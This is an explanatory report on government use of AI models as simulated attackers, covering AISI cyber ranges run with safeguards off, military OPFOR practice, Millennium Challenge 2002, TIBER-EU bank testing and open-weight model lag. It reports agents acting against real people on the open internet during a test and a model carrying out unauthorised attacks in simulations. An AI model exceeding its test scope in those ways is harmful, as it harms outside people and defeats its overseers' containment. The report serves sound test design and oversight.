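# AI models as opposing forces in government red teaming

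## What an opposing force is, and how an AI model can play one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, regularly has a model try to break into a cyber range, a practice computer network that simulates real systems. A typical task is to find a protected piece of data inside the network. For these tests, AISI switches off the filters that the model's developer normally uses to block dangerous behaviour, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

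In such a test, the model plays the enemy. Soldiers and computer security specialists have long played this role for their own side. The two professions call similar jobs by different terms that newcomers easily confuse.

### The people who play the enemy

An opposing force (OPFOR) is a unit, team or system that plays the enemy in an exercise and tries to win. The term comes from the military. The U.S. Army keeps several professional OPFOR units for other units to train against, including the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment in California's Mojave Desert. Army Regulation 350-2, cited in the *TTC Student Handbook* (2020), calls for an enemy that is "non-cooperative, free-thinking, and capability-based". This means that the OPFOR does not lose deliberately, it chooses its own moves, and its planners base it on what hostile forces are able to do. It need not represent a single country, since the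 Army combines abilities that adversaries have now or will probably have soon. Its purpose is still to train the unit it fights, so an OPFOR that always wins but teaches that unit nothing has failed. In a 2007 manual quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Army asked for a "challenging, uncooperative sparring partner".

In its computer security glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". Unlike a criminal gang, a red team has permission, and its purpose is to show the defenders what a successful attack would do to them and which of their defences work. Under NIST's definition of the *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the defenders, called the blue team, typically have to hold out over a significant period and in realistic working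 conditions.

The referees form the white cell, which NIST calls the "white team". They help set the rules, and they keep score, deal with problems and make sure the mock attack does not disrupt the defenders' real work. According to NIST's *White Team* entry, they normally also assess the exercise afterwards and share the lessons. The name is also used when the red team attacks unannounced. In that case, only a small white team knows of the attack in advance, and it watches to make sure the attackers stay within their limits.

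Adversary emulation is a narrower form of red teaming, in which the team copies the recorded behaviour of a particular real attacker. Strom, Schulz and Nickels (2021) wrote *Adversary Emulation and Red Teaming* for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. The paper justifies the restriction by pointing out that some red teams use favourite tools because they work, and do not always know how far their own methods overlap with those of the attackers their client has reason to fear. An emulation team starts instead from intelligence about one group, such as the Iranian group OilRig, and keeps to that group's methods. The match is never perfect, partly because few public reports describe how attackers string their steps together. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* fills that gap from general red-team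 experience and leaves operators some latitude in carrying out each step.

Suppose a red team, an emulation team and an OPFOR all find the same unlocked door. The red team goes through it. The client asked the emulation team about a particular group, so the team leaves the door alone if that group is not known to use such doors. The OPFOR has more freedom than the emulation team because it makes its own plan, but it uses the equipment and doctrine of a plausible enemy.

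A model on AISI's cyber range doesn't exactly fit any of these descriptions, because it acts as a red team with no blue team opposing it. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that this would take a human about 20 hours, and a model first completed it in 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that AISI's ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools, and any penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the same model could attack a well-defended system.

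### Safeguards, and why a tester might want them off

Developers add safeguards to the models they release to the public. They train the models to refuse harmful requests, use filters (which they often call classifiers) to block inputs and outputs that look dangerous, and monitor use to help them notice customers who misuse the models. An unrestricted model is one that testers run with some or all of these safeguards switched off, or one that never had them.

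If a model refuses to attack a network, the tester learns that the safeguards held but not whether the model could have succeeded. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI acknowledged that testers might have to get past safeguards to measure a model's underlying abilities. The safeguards have to stay on when testers are measuring how well they work, which AISI treats as a separate kind of test.

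The other reason is that attackers will not respect a safeguard they can get around. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so no company controls how an attacker uses it. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap holds, a closed model with its filters off today gives a fair idea of what an attacker could run privately within about half a year.

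AISI stresses that the public cannot buy the models in the configurations it tests, so a strong result in these tests does not mean that every chatbot subscriber has access to the same capabilities. A weak result does not show that a model is harmless, either. In 2024 AISI wrote that its methods had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might.

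"Unrestricted" is also a matter of degree. In its July 2026 cyber tests, AISI disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, but the models still had their alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. Readers of such test results should check which safeguards were off.

### What an attacker could do, and what an adversary might choose

Switching off safeguards widens the range of things a model will do but does not give it an enemy's aims. The agent on a cyber range has a goal and tools but no identity, and because it faces no penalty for setting off alarms, it has no reason to avoid detection. An intelligence service that had spent a year getting into a foreign ministry would care a lot about staying unnoticed, and might decide not to attack at all.

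The operators of a hostile-persona model instruct or train it to decide and speak as a particular adversary, such as the leadership of a hostile state in a wargame, and watch whether it escalates, bluffs or backs down. They may not need to change the model's safeguards. A public chatbot will generally agree to argue as a foreign minister in an invented crisis, because doing so doesn't help anyone carry out a real attack.

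A model can therefore be unrestricted, have a persona, or both. The agent on AISI's range is unrestricted and has no persona, while the chatbot that plays the foreign minister has a persona and all of its safeguards. A model used for adversary emulation would often need to be unrestricted and have a persona, because it would have to be able to attack, but only in the way one recorded group does.

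The two kinds of model support different conclusions. An unrestricted model gives evidence of capability. If it takes over a network even once, an attacker with the same model and starting position could do so too. A hostile-persona model is supposed to give evidence of intention, but a single run proves very little because the model's choice may have nothing to do with the adversary. Its safeguards may make it milder than the government it plays, or its training texts may have given it a caricature of that government. An official who treats an unrestricted model's attack as a forecast of what a hostile state will do confuses ability with intent. An official who is reassured by a persona's restraint makes the reverse mistake, which may be more dangerous.

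Some tests fall between the two. When the concern is an inexperienced criminal, AISI recommends prompts that reflect their limited knowledge, which testers could take from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. These prompts reproduce a particular attacker's skill but not their aims.

Researchers also build models to misbehave so that auditors can practise detecting them. AISI published the results of one such exercise in December 2025.

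### Red teaming a model, and red teaming with one

In AI policy, "red teaming" commonly means people attacking a model. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, defines it as "time-bound evaluation of risks posed by AI systems". AISI has specialists either take a model through the steps of a set scenario, such as a particular crime, or give it a broad goal and see how far it gets. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers competitions in which entrants develop new attacks against AI models and their defences.

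In red teaming with a model, the model is the attacker rather than the target. In a project published in July 2026, AISI used several frontier models, the most capable of their time, to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. One of them found a five-step chain that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The model found it for less than £150 in usage charges, and AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

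The cyber range tests fall between these cases. The model attacks, as it did on the research platform, but AISI designed the practice network and runs the test to learn about the model. On the research platform, AISI used the model to learn about the platform. A ministry therefore can't find out whether its own defences would hold from a model's score on somebody else's range. It would have to let the model attack its network, or a faithful copy of it, while its own blue team defends it.

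### The government bodies

The British government set up AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI describes itself as the largest government team in the world devoted to AI safety and security research. It tests models before and after release, and developers let it switch off their filters because they trust it as a testing partner.

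Another body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is responsible for defending networks. The NCSC advises organisations on security, runs a scheme of basic protections called Cyber Essentials and offers a free Early Warning service. It has also published advice with AISI on how defenders can use advanced AI and prepare for it. AISI finds out what an attacking model can do, and the NCSC has an ongoing relationship with the people who need that information.

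AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre's official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the assessments it published up to the summer of 2026 carry the older name. The "SI systems" mentioned on that page are ordinary commercial AI models.

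The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release. The TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) handles matters that cross departmental lines. Its members include the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency, and according to NIST more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

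The American work is harder for an outsider to judge than the British. By November 2026 the US centre had stopped publishing its research, and it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the administration had asked the centre's leadership to report informally to a White House office. NIST does list guidance from the centre under its new name, including a draft on how to measure how much AI help adds to a person's abilities. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and then kept it private.

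### Four judgements

An official who has to approve a test with an adversarial model, or assess one afterwards, must make four judgements. The first is whether the test needs an adversarial model. If a human red team, or a model with its safeguards on, would answer the question just as well, the other three judgements are unnecessary.

If the test does need such a model, the official has to judge its fidelity, or how closely it matches the real adversary in ability, aims, methods and restraint. An agent on an undefended range may come close in ability even though nobody has tried to reproduce the adversary's restraint. The official also has to judge containment, the technical and organisational limits that keep the model's actions inside the test. Officials could no longer treat containment as a formality after July 2026, when agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organisations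 on the open internet. The last judgement is about the use of results, which covers who receives them, how soon, and whether the recipients can fix a weakness before a real attacker finds it.

These judgements can conflict. AISI gave its agents open internet access for fidelity, because a capable human attacker would have it, but that access also let the agents reach people outside the test.

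## How armies and cyber testers play the enemy

Armies have fought simulated enemies for decades, and financial regulators now make large banks face simulated hackers. Both have had to decide who defines the enemy, how far it may go and who acts on the findings. Anyone planning to use an AI model as the enemy can borrow much of their procedure, though it depends on the attacker being human in ways that are easy to overlook.

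### A standing enemy with a rulebook

The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment fights one visiting unit after another over the same stretch of desert, so it knows the ground and the enemy tactics it imitates far better than an improvised enemy could. The Navy has a similar unit for air combat, an aggressor squadron at Fallon, Nevada. *Red Teaming* (Sandoz, 2001) cites both units as examples of training against thinking opponents.

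The commander of an opposing force (OPFOR) plans its operations, but Army documents define the force itself. In 2007 the Army set out the enemy's structure in the *Opposing Force Organization Guide*, which is no longer current. The current rule is Army Regulation 350-2, *Operational Environment and Opposing Force Program* (2015), and the TC 7-100 series of training circulars supplies the detail. *Opposing Force Threat Tactics Course* (2021), a leaflet from the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, describes an OPFOR built from those documents and from a training setting that many units share. The enemy in these documents is a "hybrid threat", which can combine regular troops with guerrillas and criminals.

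The Army gave TRADOC's intelligence staff, known as G-2, the job of deciding whether this enemy is realistic, rather than leaving it to the unit in training or the OPFOR. According to TRADOC's *OEE Red Diamond MAY16* (2016), Regulation 350-2 makes G-2 responsible for the OPFOR programme across the whole Army, and the circulars are based on a study of regular forces, irregular forces, criminal organisations and terrorism. An older page, TRADOC's *Deputy Chief of Staff, G-2*, calls G-2 the command's "threat approval authority".

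How often anyone repeats the check is less clear. The U.S. Army's *Combat Training Center Program* (2013) introduced an accreditation programme for the Army's large training centres and had TRADOC help them twice a year with an assessment of the "operational environment", the Army's term for the conditions, including the enemy, in which a unit will fight. The Army replaced that regulation with *Combat Training Center Program* (2018), so the six-month interval may no longer apply.

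Approval covers only the design of the enemy, so the Army depends on its referees to judge whether a particular battle was realistic. After the battle, the referees lead an after-action review, in which the unit compares its plan with what happened, works out why they differed and decides what to change. A unit that loses badly may learn more from the review than one that wins. The OPFOR commander can explain what the enemy was trying to do and which of the unit's mistakes it exploited.

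Intelligence reports cannot fully describe how an enemy might fight. Sandoz had led the red team in the first joint experiment run for US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed ways for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines to fight together. He wanted planners to consider what intelligence services could document, what an opponent could feasibly build or buy, and how a clever opponent would adapt to American methods. He complained that the "validated threat" behind most weapons purchases usually covered only what was already documented. His example of adaptation was the Serbian forces in Kosovo, who used decoys and switched on their air defences only occasionally, which forced NATO aircraft to stay at heights where their bombing was less accurate.

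Sandoz also warned that large institutions tolerate surprises poorly, and an adaptive enemy produces them. In the paper's foreword, however, his programme director, Ted Gold, cautioned that a formidable opponent introduced too early can kill a good idea before anyone has developed it.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Eighteen months later, Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge 2002, which is still the standard example of an exercise that constrained its own opposing force.

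Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002, which ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, cost $250 million and involved more than 13,500 service members. Some moved real ships and aircraft, while others fought in linked computer simulations. U.S. Joint Forces Command organised the event, and its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* gives the purpose as assessing "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American forces with far better information could win quickly. This idea relied on effects-based operations, which combine military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure, and on operational net assessment, an analysis of the enemy's politics, economy and society as well as its armed forces.

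*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the events from interviews with most of the senior officials. The scenario was set in the Gulf in 2007. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led a blue team of 350, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led an OPFOR of 90. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had personally chosen Van Riper and promised beforehand that the OPFOR could win.

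Blue opened with an ultimatum that ended by demanding surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. His forces fired missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rushed the fleet. They sank 19 American ships, including the carrier, in perhaps ten minutes. Kernan had real paratroopers and marines waiting to practise a landing, so he told the white cell to refloat the simulated ships and continue the exercise.

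Van Riper objected to more than the refloating. He set out his complaints in a secret report dated 12 August 2002, three days before the exercise ended. The report is now public as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). From 29 July, he wrote, the exercise director sent orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff, so blue no longer faced an enemy commander who could think and adapt. The white cell had red air-defence units switch on their radars and absorb the expected strikes. When blue lacked the forces to attack all four disputed islands, the white cell told the OPFOR to script a surrender on two of them. Blue's sensors never found the red commander in the simulation, so the organisers scripted his location each day until his planned death on 9 August. Blue also fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than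 it could have had, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Van Riper concluded that the result had been fixed since at least 31 July, and that the event could count only as a training exercise.

Kernan replied at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as though it were an exercise. An exercise measures trained forces against settled doctrine, while an experiment tests an idea, and its organisers must complete every part in the time available. The transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, commanders would have waited for chemical contamination to clear or landed somewhere else, but the organisers could do neither, so they forbade Van Riper to use chemical weapons at that point. Kernan denied that anyone had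 decided the outcome in advance. He regretted using the words "free play", and he granted that much of what Van Riper said was valid for someone who saw only the OPFOR's side.

He also offered an explanation for the sinking of the fleet. Real ships in the exercise had to stay in training lanes close to the American coast, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match. This suddenly put ships that would normally have fought from beyond the horizon within sight of the enemy's shore. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because these kept shooting at civilian traffic.

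The sinking is therefore weak evidence for the common version of the story, in which a carrier group was defenceless against speedboats and cheap missiles. Van Riper's report contains a partial check on the second excuse. A retired naval officer recalculated the losses without any hits by air-launched missiles, because the simulation had not let blue's missiles intercept those, and found that blue would have lost only one ship fewer. But the recalculation did not account for the ships' position, so Kernan's point about the training lanes stands.

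Van Riper has the stronger case about the later scripting. The organisers gave inconsistent reasons for banning chemical weapons. Kernan told the press that time was short, but Van Riper recorded that the exercise director first called their use out of character for the red commander, and that the reason given for a later refusal was the exercise's secrecy classification. In its final report, which Zenko quotes, Joint Forces Command conceded that the white cell constrained the OPFOR until "the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a blue victory.

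Most of the constraints had a sensible purpose, and leaving 13,500 people idle after ten minutes would have been a great waste. But officials were wrong to treat what happened afterwards as evidence about the concepts. According to Zenko, senior officials said in press conferences that the exercise had validated every major concept. Kernan was more careful, putting forward only two of his four main concepts as ready and saying that effects-based operations needed more work. The last two weeks could not show whether rapid decisive operations would defeat a determined enemy, because no such enemy was present.

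Officials reviewing later exercises can use Van Riper's method, which was to list each intervention, give the white cell's reason for it and rate how much it would distort the assessment. He judged that biased coverage by the simulated news network had only a minor effect, while the loss of an independent red commander had a very significant one. With such a list, readers can keep the results from before an intervention and discard those it spoiled, but only if the list is available to them. The Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for Van Riper's report and then released only part of it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

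### Copying a particular attacker

Financial regulators leave less room for this kind of quarrel by having the parties write down most of the limits before the attack begins. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, testers attack a firm's live systems, and regulators require firms that matter to the whole financial sector to undergo the tests, as American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) recommends simulating malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers, because a firm may have fewer defences inside its network than at the edge.

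The EU's equivalent is TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank (ECB) published in 2018 and revised in 2025. It began as a voluntary framework. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has obliged selected financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the binding requirements for these tests, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how the largest banks can use TIBER-EU to meet them.

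The tests take place on live systems, so a mistake can interrupt payments or expose customers' data. A small control team inside the bank acts much like a white cell and normally keeps the test secret from the blue team. Because the control team works for the bank being tested, the public authority appoints a test manager to oversee it.

#### From intelligence to a plan

An outside company first studies the bank and its likely attackers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) calls for the company to describe the attackers' intent and usual way of working as well as their technical methods. The company also searches, as an attacker would, for leaked passwords, lookalike web addresses and staff who post too much about their jobs. Unlike a criminal gang, it has only weeks and must obey the law, so the bank may give it information that a patient attacker could have obtained.

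The company then proposes attackers and scenarios. The head of the control team chooses at least three scenarios after consulting the company, the red team and the test manager. Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability of the bank's systems (whether they work), the integrity of their data (whether it is correct) and its confidentiality (whether it stays secret). The ECB prefers realistic scenarios to merely possible ones, although one may depart from the evidence and use methods that experts expect but nobody has yet seen. This allows for the adaptive enemy that Sandoz found missing from validated threats.

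Next, the red team turns each scenario into a plan of attack. Many emulation teams use MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which divides attackers' behaviour into tactics (immediate aims, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims). ATT&CK's page on a known group lists the techniques that published reports attribute to that group. A planner can build a sequence of steps from this list, and the defenders can later go through it and mark each step as blocked, noticed or missed.

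The catalogue records what investigators have seen a group do and then published, so it lags behind the group's current practice. It also contains little about what the group could have done but chose not to, so a team imitating the group can use every technique on its page and still behave far more recklessly than the group would.

A TIBER-EU plan identifies the simulated attacker, its motives and goals, the functions it will target, and the "flags" it must reach. These flags are equivalent to the protected data on AISI's cyber range. The plan also lists the methods the testers may and may not use, including limits on deceiving staff. The control team and the test manager must both approve the plan and any later changes.

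#### Attack and replay

The attack lasts at least twelve weeks. The ECB expects the testers to depart from the plan when a route is blocked and find another, as a skilled attacker would. They can also combine the techniques of several attackers, so a TIBER-EU test is looser than MITRE's strict form of emulation. The testers log every action and report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it endangers the bank.

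If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them what the ECB calls a leg-up, such as an account on the internal network. The white cell in Millennium Challenge intervened to keep the defenders in the exercise, whereas the control team here helps the attackers so that the inner defences are tested even when the outer ones have held. Both the control team and the test manager must approve each leg-up, which should not consist of switching off a security control or handing over a flag. The red team must report each one, so anyone reading the results can see which parts of the attack the testers managed without help.

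When the test ends, the control team tells the defenders about it. The red team has four weeks to write a report for the defenders, who then write their own, setting out what they detected at each step of the attack. The two teams then meet to replay the attack and discuss what the red team could have done with more time. A purple-teaming session follows, which the ECB made mandatory in 2025. In it, the teams work together on issues the test did not cover and on other ways it might have gone. The two meetings resemble the Army's after-action review, except that these defenders did not know they were in an exercise and have to reconstruct their decisions from their records.

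| Stage of a TIBER-EU test | Time | Who approves the result |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence and choice of scenarios | About 4 to 6 weeks | Control team and test manager |
| Plan of attack | About 2 to 3 weeks | Control team and test manager |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | Control team and test manager approve any change of plan |
| Reports, replay and purple teaming | Within 10 weeks of the attack's end | Test manager assesses both reports |
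| Test summary and repair plan | Within 8 weeks of that assessment | The public authority |

#### Who signs off the repairs

The control team writes the repair plan, and the bank's management body is accountable for it. The plan must include each weakness and its root cause, the planned fix, its deadline, the staff responsible and the risk of not acting. The authority must approve the plan and a summary of the test before it signs the attestation that closes the process. If the test broke the rules, the ECB can refuse the attestation or make the bank start again. If the testers find something critical, the control team can begin repairs during the attack, in consultation with the test manager.

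The attestation certifies that the bank tested itself properly, but not that anyone has fixed the faults. Although the process prescribes almost everything else, the ECB says only that the bank's supervisor "might follow up" on the repair plan. CBEST makes supervision a formal part of its closing phase, alongside remediation and debrief, and the Bank of England's 2024 guide added advice on documenting repairs. Such follow-up matters because many of the faults are ordinary. American Banker reports that the Bank of England's 2025 review found that firms often failed to keep their systems securely configured.

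### What carries over to a model

Most of the paperwork works as well for a model as for a person. Intelligence staff can approve the enemy's design, a plan can list permitted and forbidden methods, and defenders can replay the attack from a log and name someone to make each repair. A model makes it much easier to repeat a test. Kernan said he would have preferred to test concepts in simulation, where he could stop, reset and run the same fight again. A bank undergoes one long test attack every three years, whereas a model on a cyber range can attempt the same attack a hundred times while the defenders change one setting between attempts.

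Automating the enemy may also reduce costs. Guarino, Norsworthy and colleagues (2023) write in *Cyber Reactive Adversary Framework for Training* that human experts who can play a cyber OPFOR are hard to obtain, so military cyber training takes the form of large, expensive and infrequent exercises. They built an automated adversary that imitates several groups from ATT&CK and reacts to what happens in the training network. They also gave instructors tools to monitor and adjust its behaviour, so a person remained in charge of the enemy.

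Procedures for human testers rely on them to recognise limits that aren't written down. A TIBER-EU plan cannot list every forbidden act, and the ECB encourages testers to improvise. This works because a professional who finds a hospital's password in a bank's files knows not to try it, even if the plan doesn't mention hospitals. Van Riper likewise knew without a rule that he could sink only simulated ships. A model may treat whatever the plan leaves out as permitted, or fail to detect that it has left the test. Agents acted against real people and organisations during AISI's test in July 2026, which is a reason to take this risk seriously. Planners who use a model have to write many of the unstated limits into the rules and enforce the important ones with technical controls that don't depend on the model's judgement.

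Accountability needs adjusting too. The ECB requires testers to have proven skill, a contract and no conflict of interest. A tester who ignores the rules knows they can lose work or face prosecution, but nobody can fine or prosecute a model. Responsibility therefore has to fall on a named person who chose the model, set its permissions and could have stopped it. The European rules already take a similar approach by holding the bank's management body responsible for the test's safety, even when outside contractors carry out the attack.

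In a replay, defenders ask the attackers why they took one route and not another. A model will answer the same question fluently, but the answer is less useful than it looks because it may have little to do with what produced the attack. The log is better evidence, and testers can get better evidence still by closing that route and running the attack again to see what the model does instead. A human team could not repeat the attack without remembering the first attempt.

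The public knows that Millennium Challenge was scripted because its red commander, Van Riper, objected. He gave up his command six days into the exercise and then wrote 21 pages on what the white cell had done to his forces. A model told to switch on its radars and wait for the bombs will probably comply, and its operators can't count on it to complain afterwards. When a model plays the enemy, someone other than the organisers has to record the interventions, or it may be impossible to tell a scripted victory from a real one.

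## Deciding whether a test needs an unrestricted or hostile model

Many tests that seem to need an unrestricted model do not, and some would give worse results with one. An official can usually decide by working through a few questions in order and stopping at the first that rules the model out. The first question is what the test must establish. The second is whether a human red team, a scripted tool or an ordinary model could establish it just as well. If not, the remaining questions are whether the government can get the model, and whether it has the legal authority to run the test and the means to contain it. The order matters because access to an unrestricted frontier model is rare, and an agency that has it will be tempted to look for ways to use it.

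### Starting from the question

No test can answer a question as broad as "How dangerous is AI to this ministry?", but a narrower question usually makes clear what sort of opponent the test needs. If officials want to know whether a model could take over a network like theirs, they are testing ability, and they will learn nothing from a model that refuses to try. If they fear that their security staff would miss an intruder, they are testing the staff, and a human intruder may do just as well. If they want to know what a rival government would do in a crisis, they are asking about its intentions, which they can't learn by switching off a model's filters. A department that wants to know whether its chatbot would help a fraudster has to leave the safeguards on, because it is testing them.

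The decision also depends on the period the test has to cover. Attackers today can use any model they can rent, steal or download. A ministry buying a system to run for ten years has to consider the models attackers will have later, and may need to test with a stronger model than they can get now.

It also helps to write down beforehand what the ministry will do if the model succeeds and if it fails. A ministry that has already decided to replace an old system will do so whatever the result, so attacking that system with a model adds risk with no benefit.

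### Simpler ways to get an answer

For an attack on live systems, a human red team is usually the better choice, because people recognise unwritten limits. But people are slow and expensive, and they can't show defenders an attack by software that works on every machine at once without stopping. A ministry worried about the speed of attacks needs some kind of automated opponent.

The opponent in a test may only need to be a script. A script carries out a fixed list of known attack steps in the same order every time, so defenders can check that an alarm goes off, repair it if it doesn't, and run the script again. It will not find routes that weren't written into it, which also makes it much less likely than a model to end up in somebody else's network.

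Frontier models can also search for weaknesses without playing an enemy. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilots with frontier AI helped the British government find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its systems. A department that hasn't yet done this kind of search would learn little from an adversarial model, which would probably get in through faults the search would have found.

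As a compromise, some developers now sell models that will do offensive security work for vetted customers but are supposed to respect the limits they set. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model trained to find weaknesses and confirm that an attacker could exploit them, while staying within its authorised scope. Such a model resembles a professional red-teamer more closely than an unrestricted model does. However, the claim that it stays within scope is OpenAI's own, and a buyer should test it. In September 2026, AISI found that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

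### What an open-weight model can stand in for

Governments and criminals can both download open-weight models without anyone's permission. This makes such models useful opponents, provided that officials know how far the models trail the best closed ones.

The most detailed public measurements are in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones suited to a technically minded novice to ones suited to an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models from four months earlier. On AISI's cyber ranges, where a model has to sustain a long attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's internal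 tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. When a model stalls partway through a range, the score also doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot planned to release its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a real flaw in the software that runs scripts in Chrome and measures how far it can turn the flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent,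 against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, which the most capable models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The agencies also ran Kimi K3 ten times on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reported.

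These scores are consistent with a lag of only a few months, because the frontier had just jumped. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured, which left models only a few months behind much weaker by comparison. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its lag figure whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

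AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and AISI judged that the gap between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held". Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Two OpenAI models had already beaten it by then, according to Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026), so the best closed models had advanced again. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar figure using an index of cyber ability.

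| Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 70 short tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 short tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier of the time | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
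| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Three new ranges | About 4 months to release, 5 to open weights | AISI |

Officials can therefore keep planning for ordinary attackers to have a similar model about half a year after a closed model is released. Price will not deter attackers much. A full-length attempt on "The Last Ones" cost AISI roughly $85 with either Claude Opus model. At the developers' advertised prices, it would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

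Half a year is a poor forecast for some attackers, though. It is too long for a hostile state that has its own models or steals someone else's, or for a skilled criminal who gets round a closed model's safeguards in its first week on sale. It may be too short for an ordinary criminal, who also needs access to the victim's network and a way to make money from the break-in. AISI did not try especially hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured. The figures also cover only cyber attacks, so officials shouldn't apply them to biological weapons or other threats.

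A developer could widen the gap by removing dangerous material from a model's training. Moonshot says it did something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). AISI's result on the same model suggests that plenty of hacking skill remained.

An open-weight model is the right opponent for testing what an ordinary attacker could do now. An unrestricted frontier model is too strong for that test, but it is the right choice for testing what the same attacker could do in six months. The ministry can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, and no company can withdraw or change it between tests. But it needs the same containment as any other attacking model, and a ministry that uses a foreign one should remember that CAISI checks such models for hidden backdoors.

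### The case for switching safeguards off, and the case against

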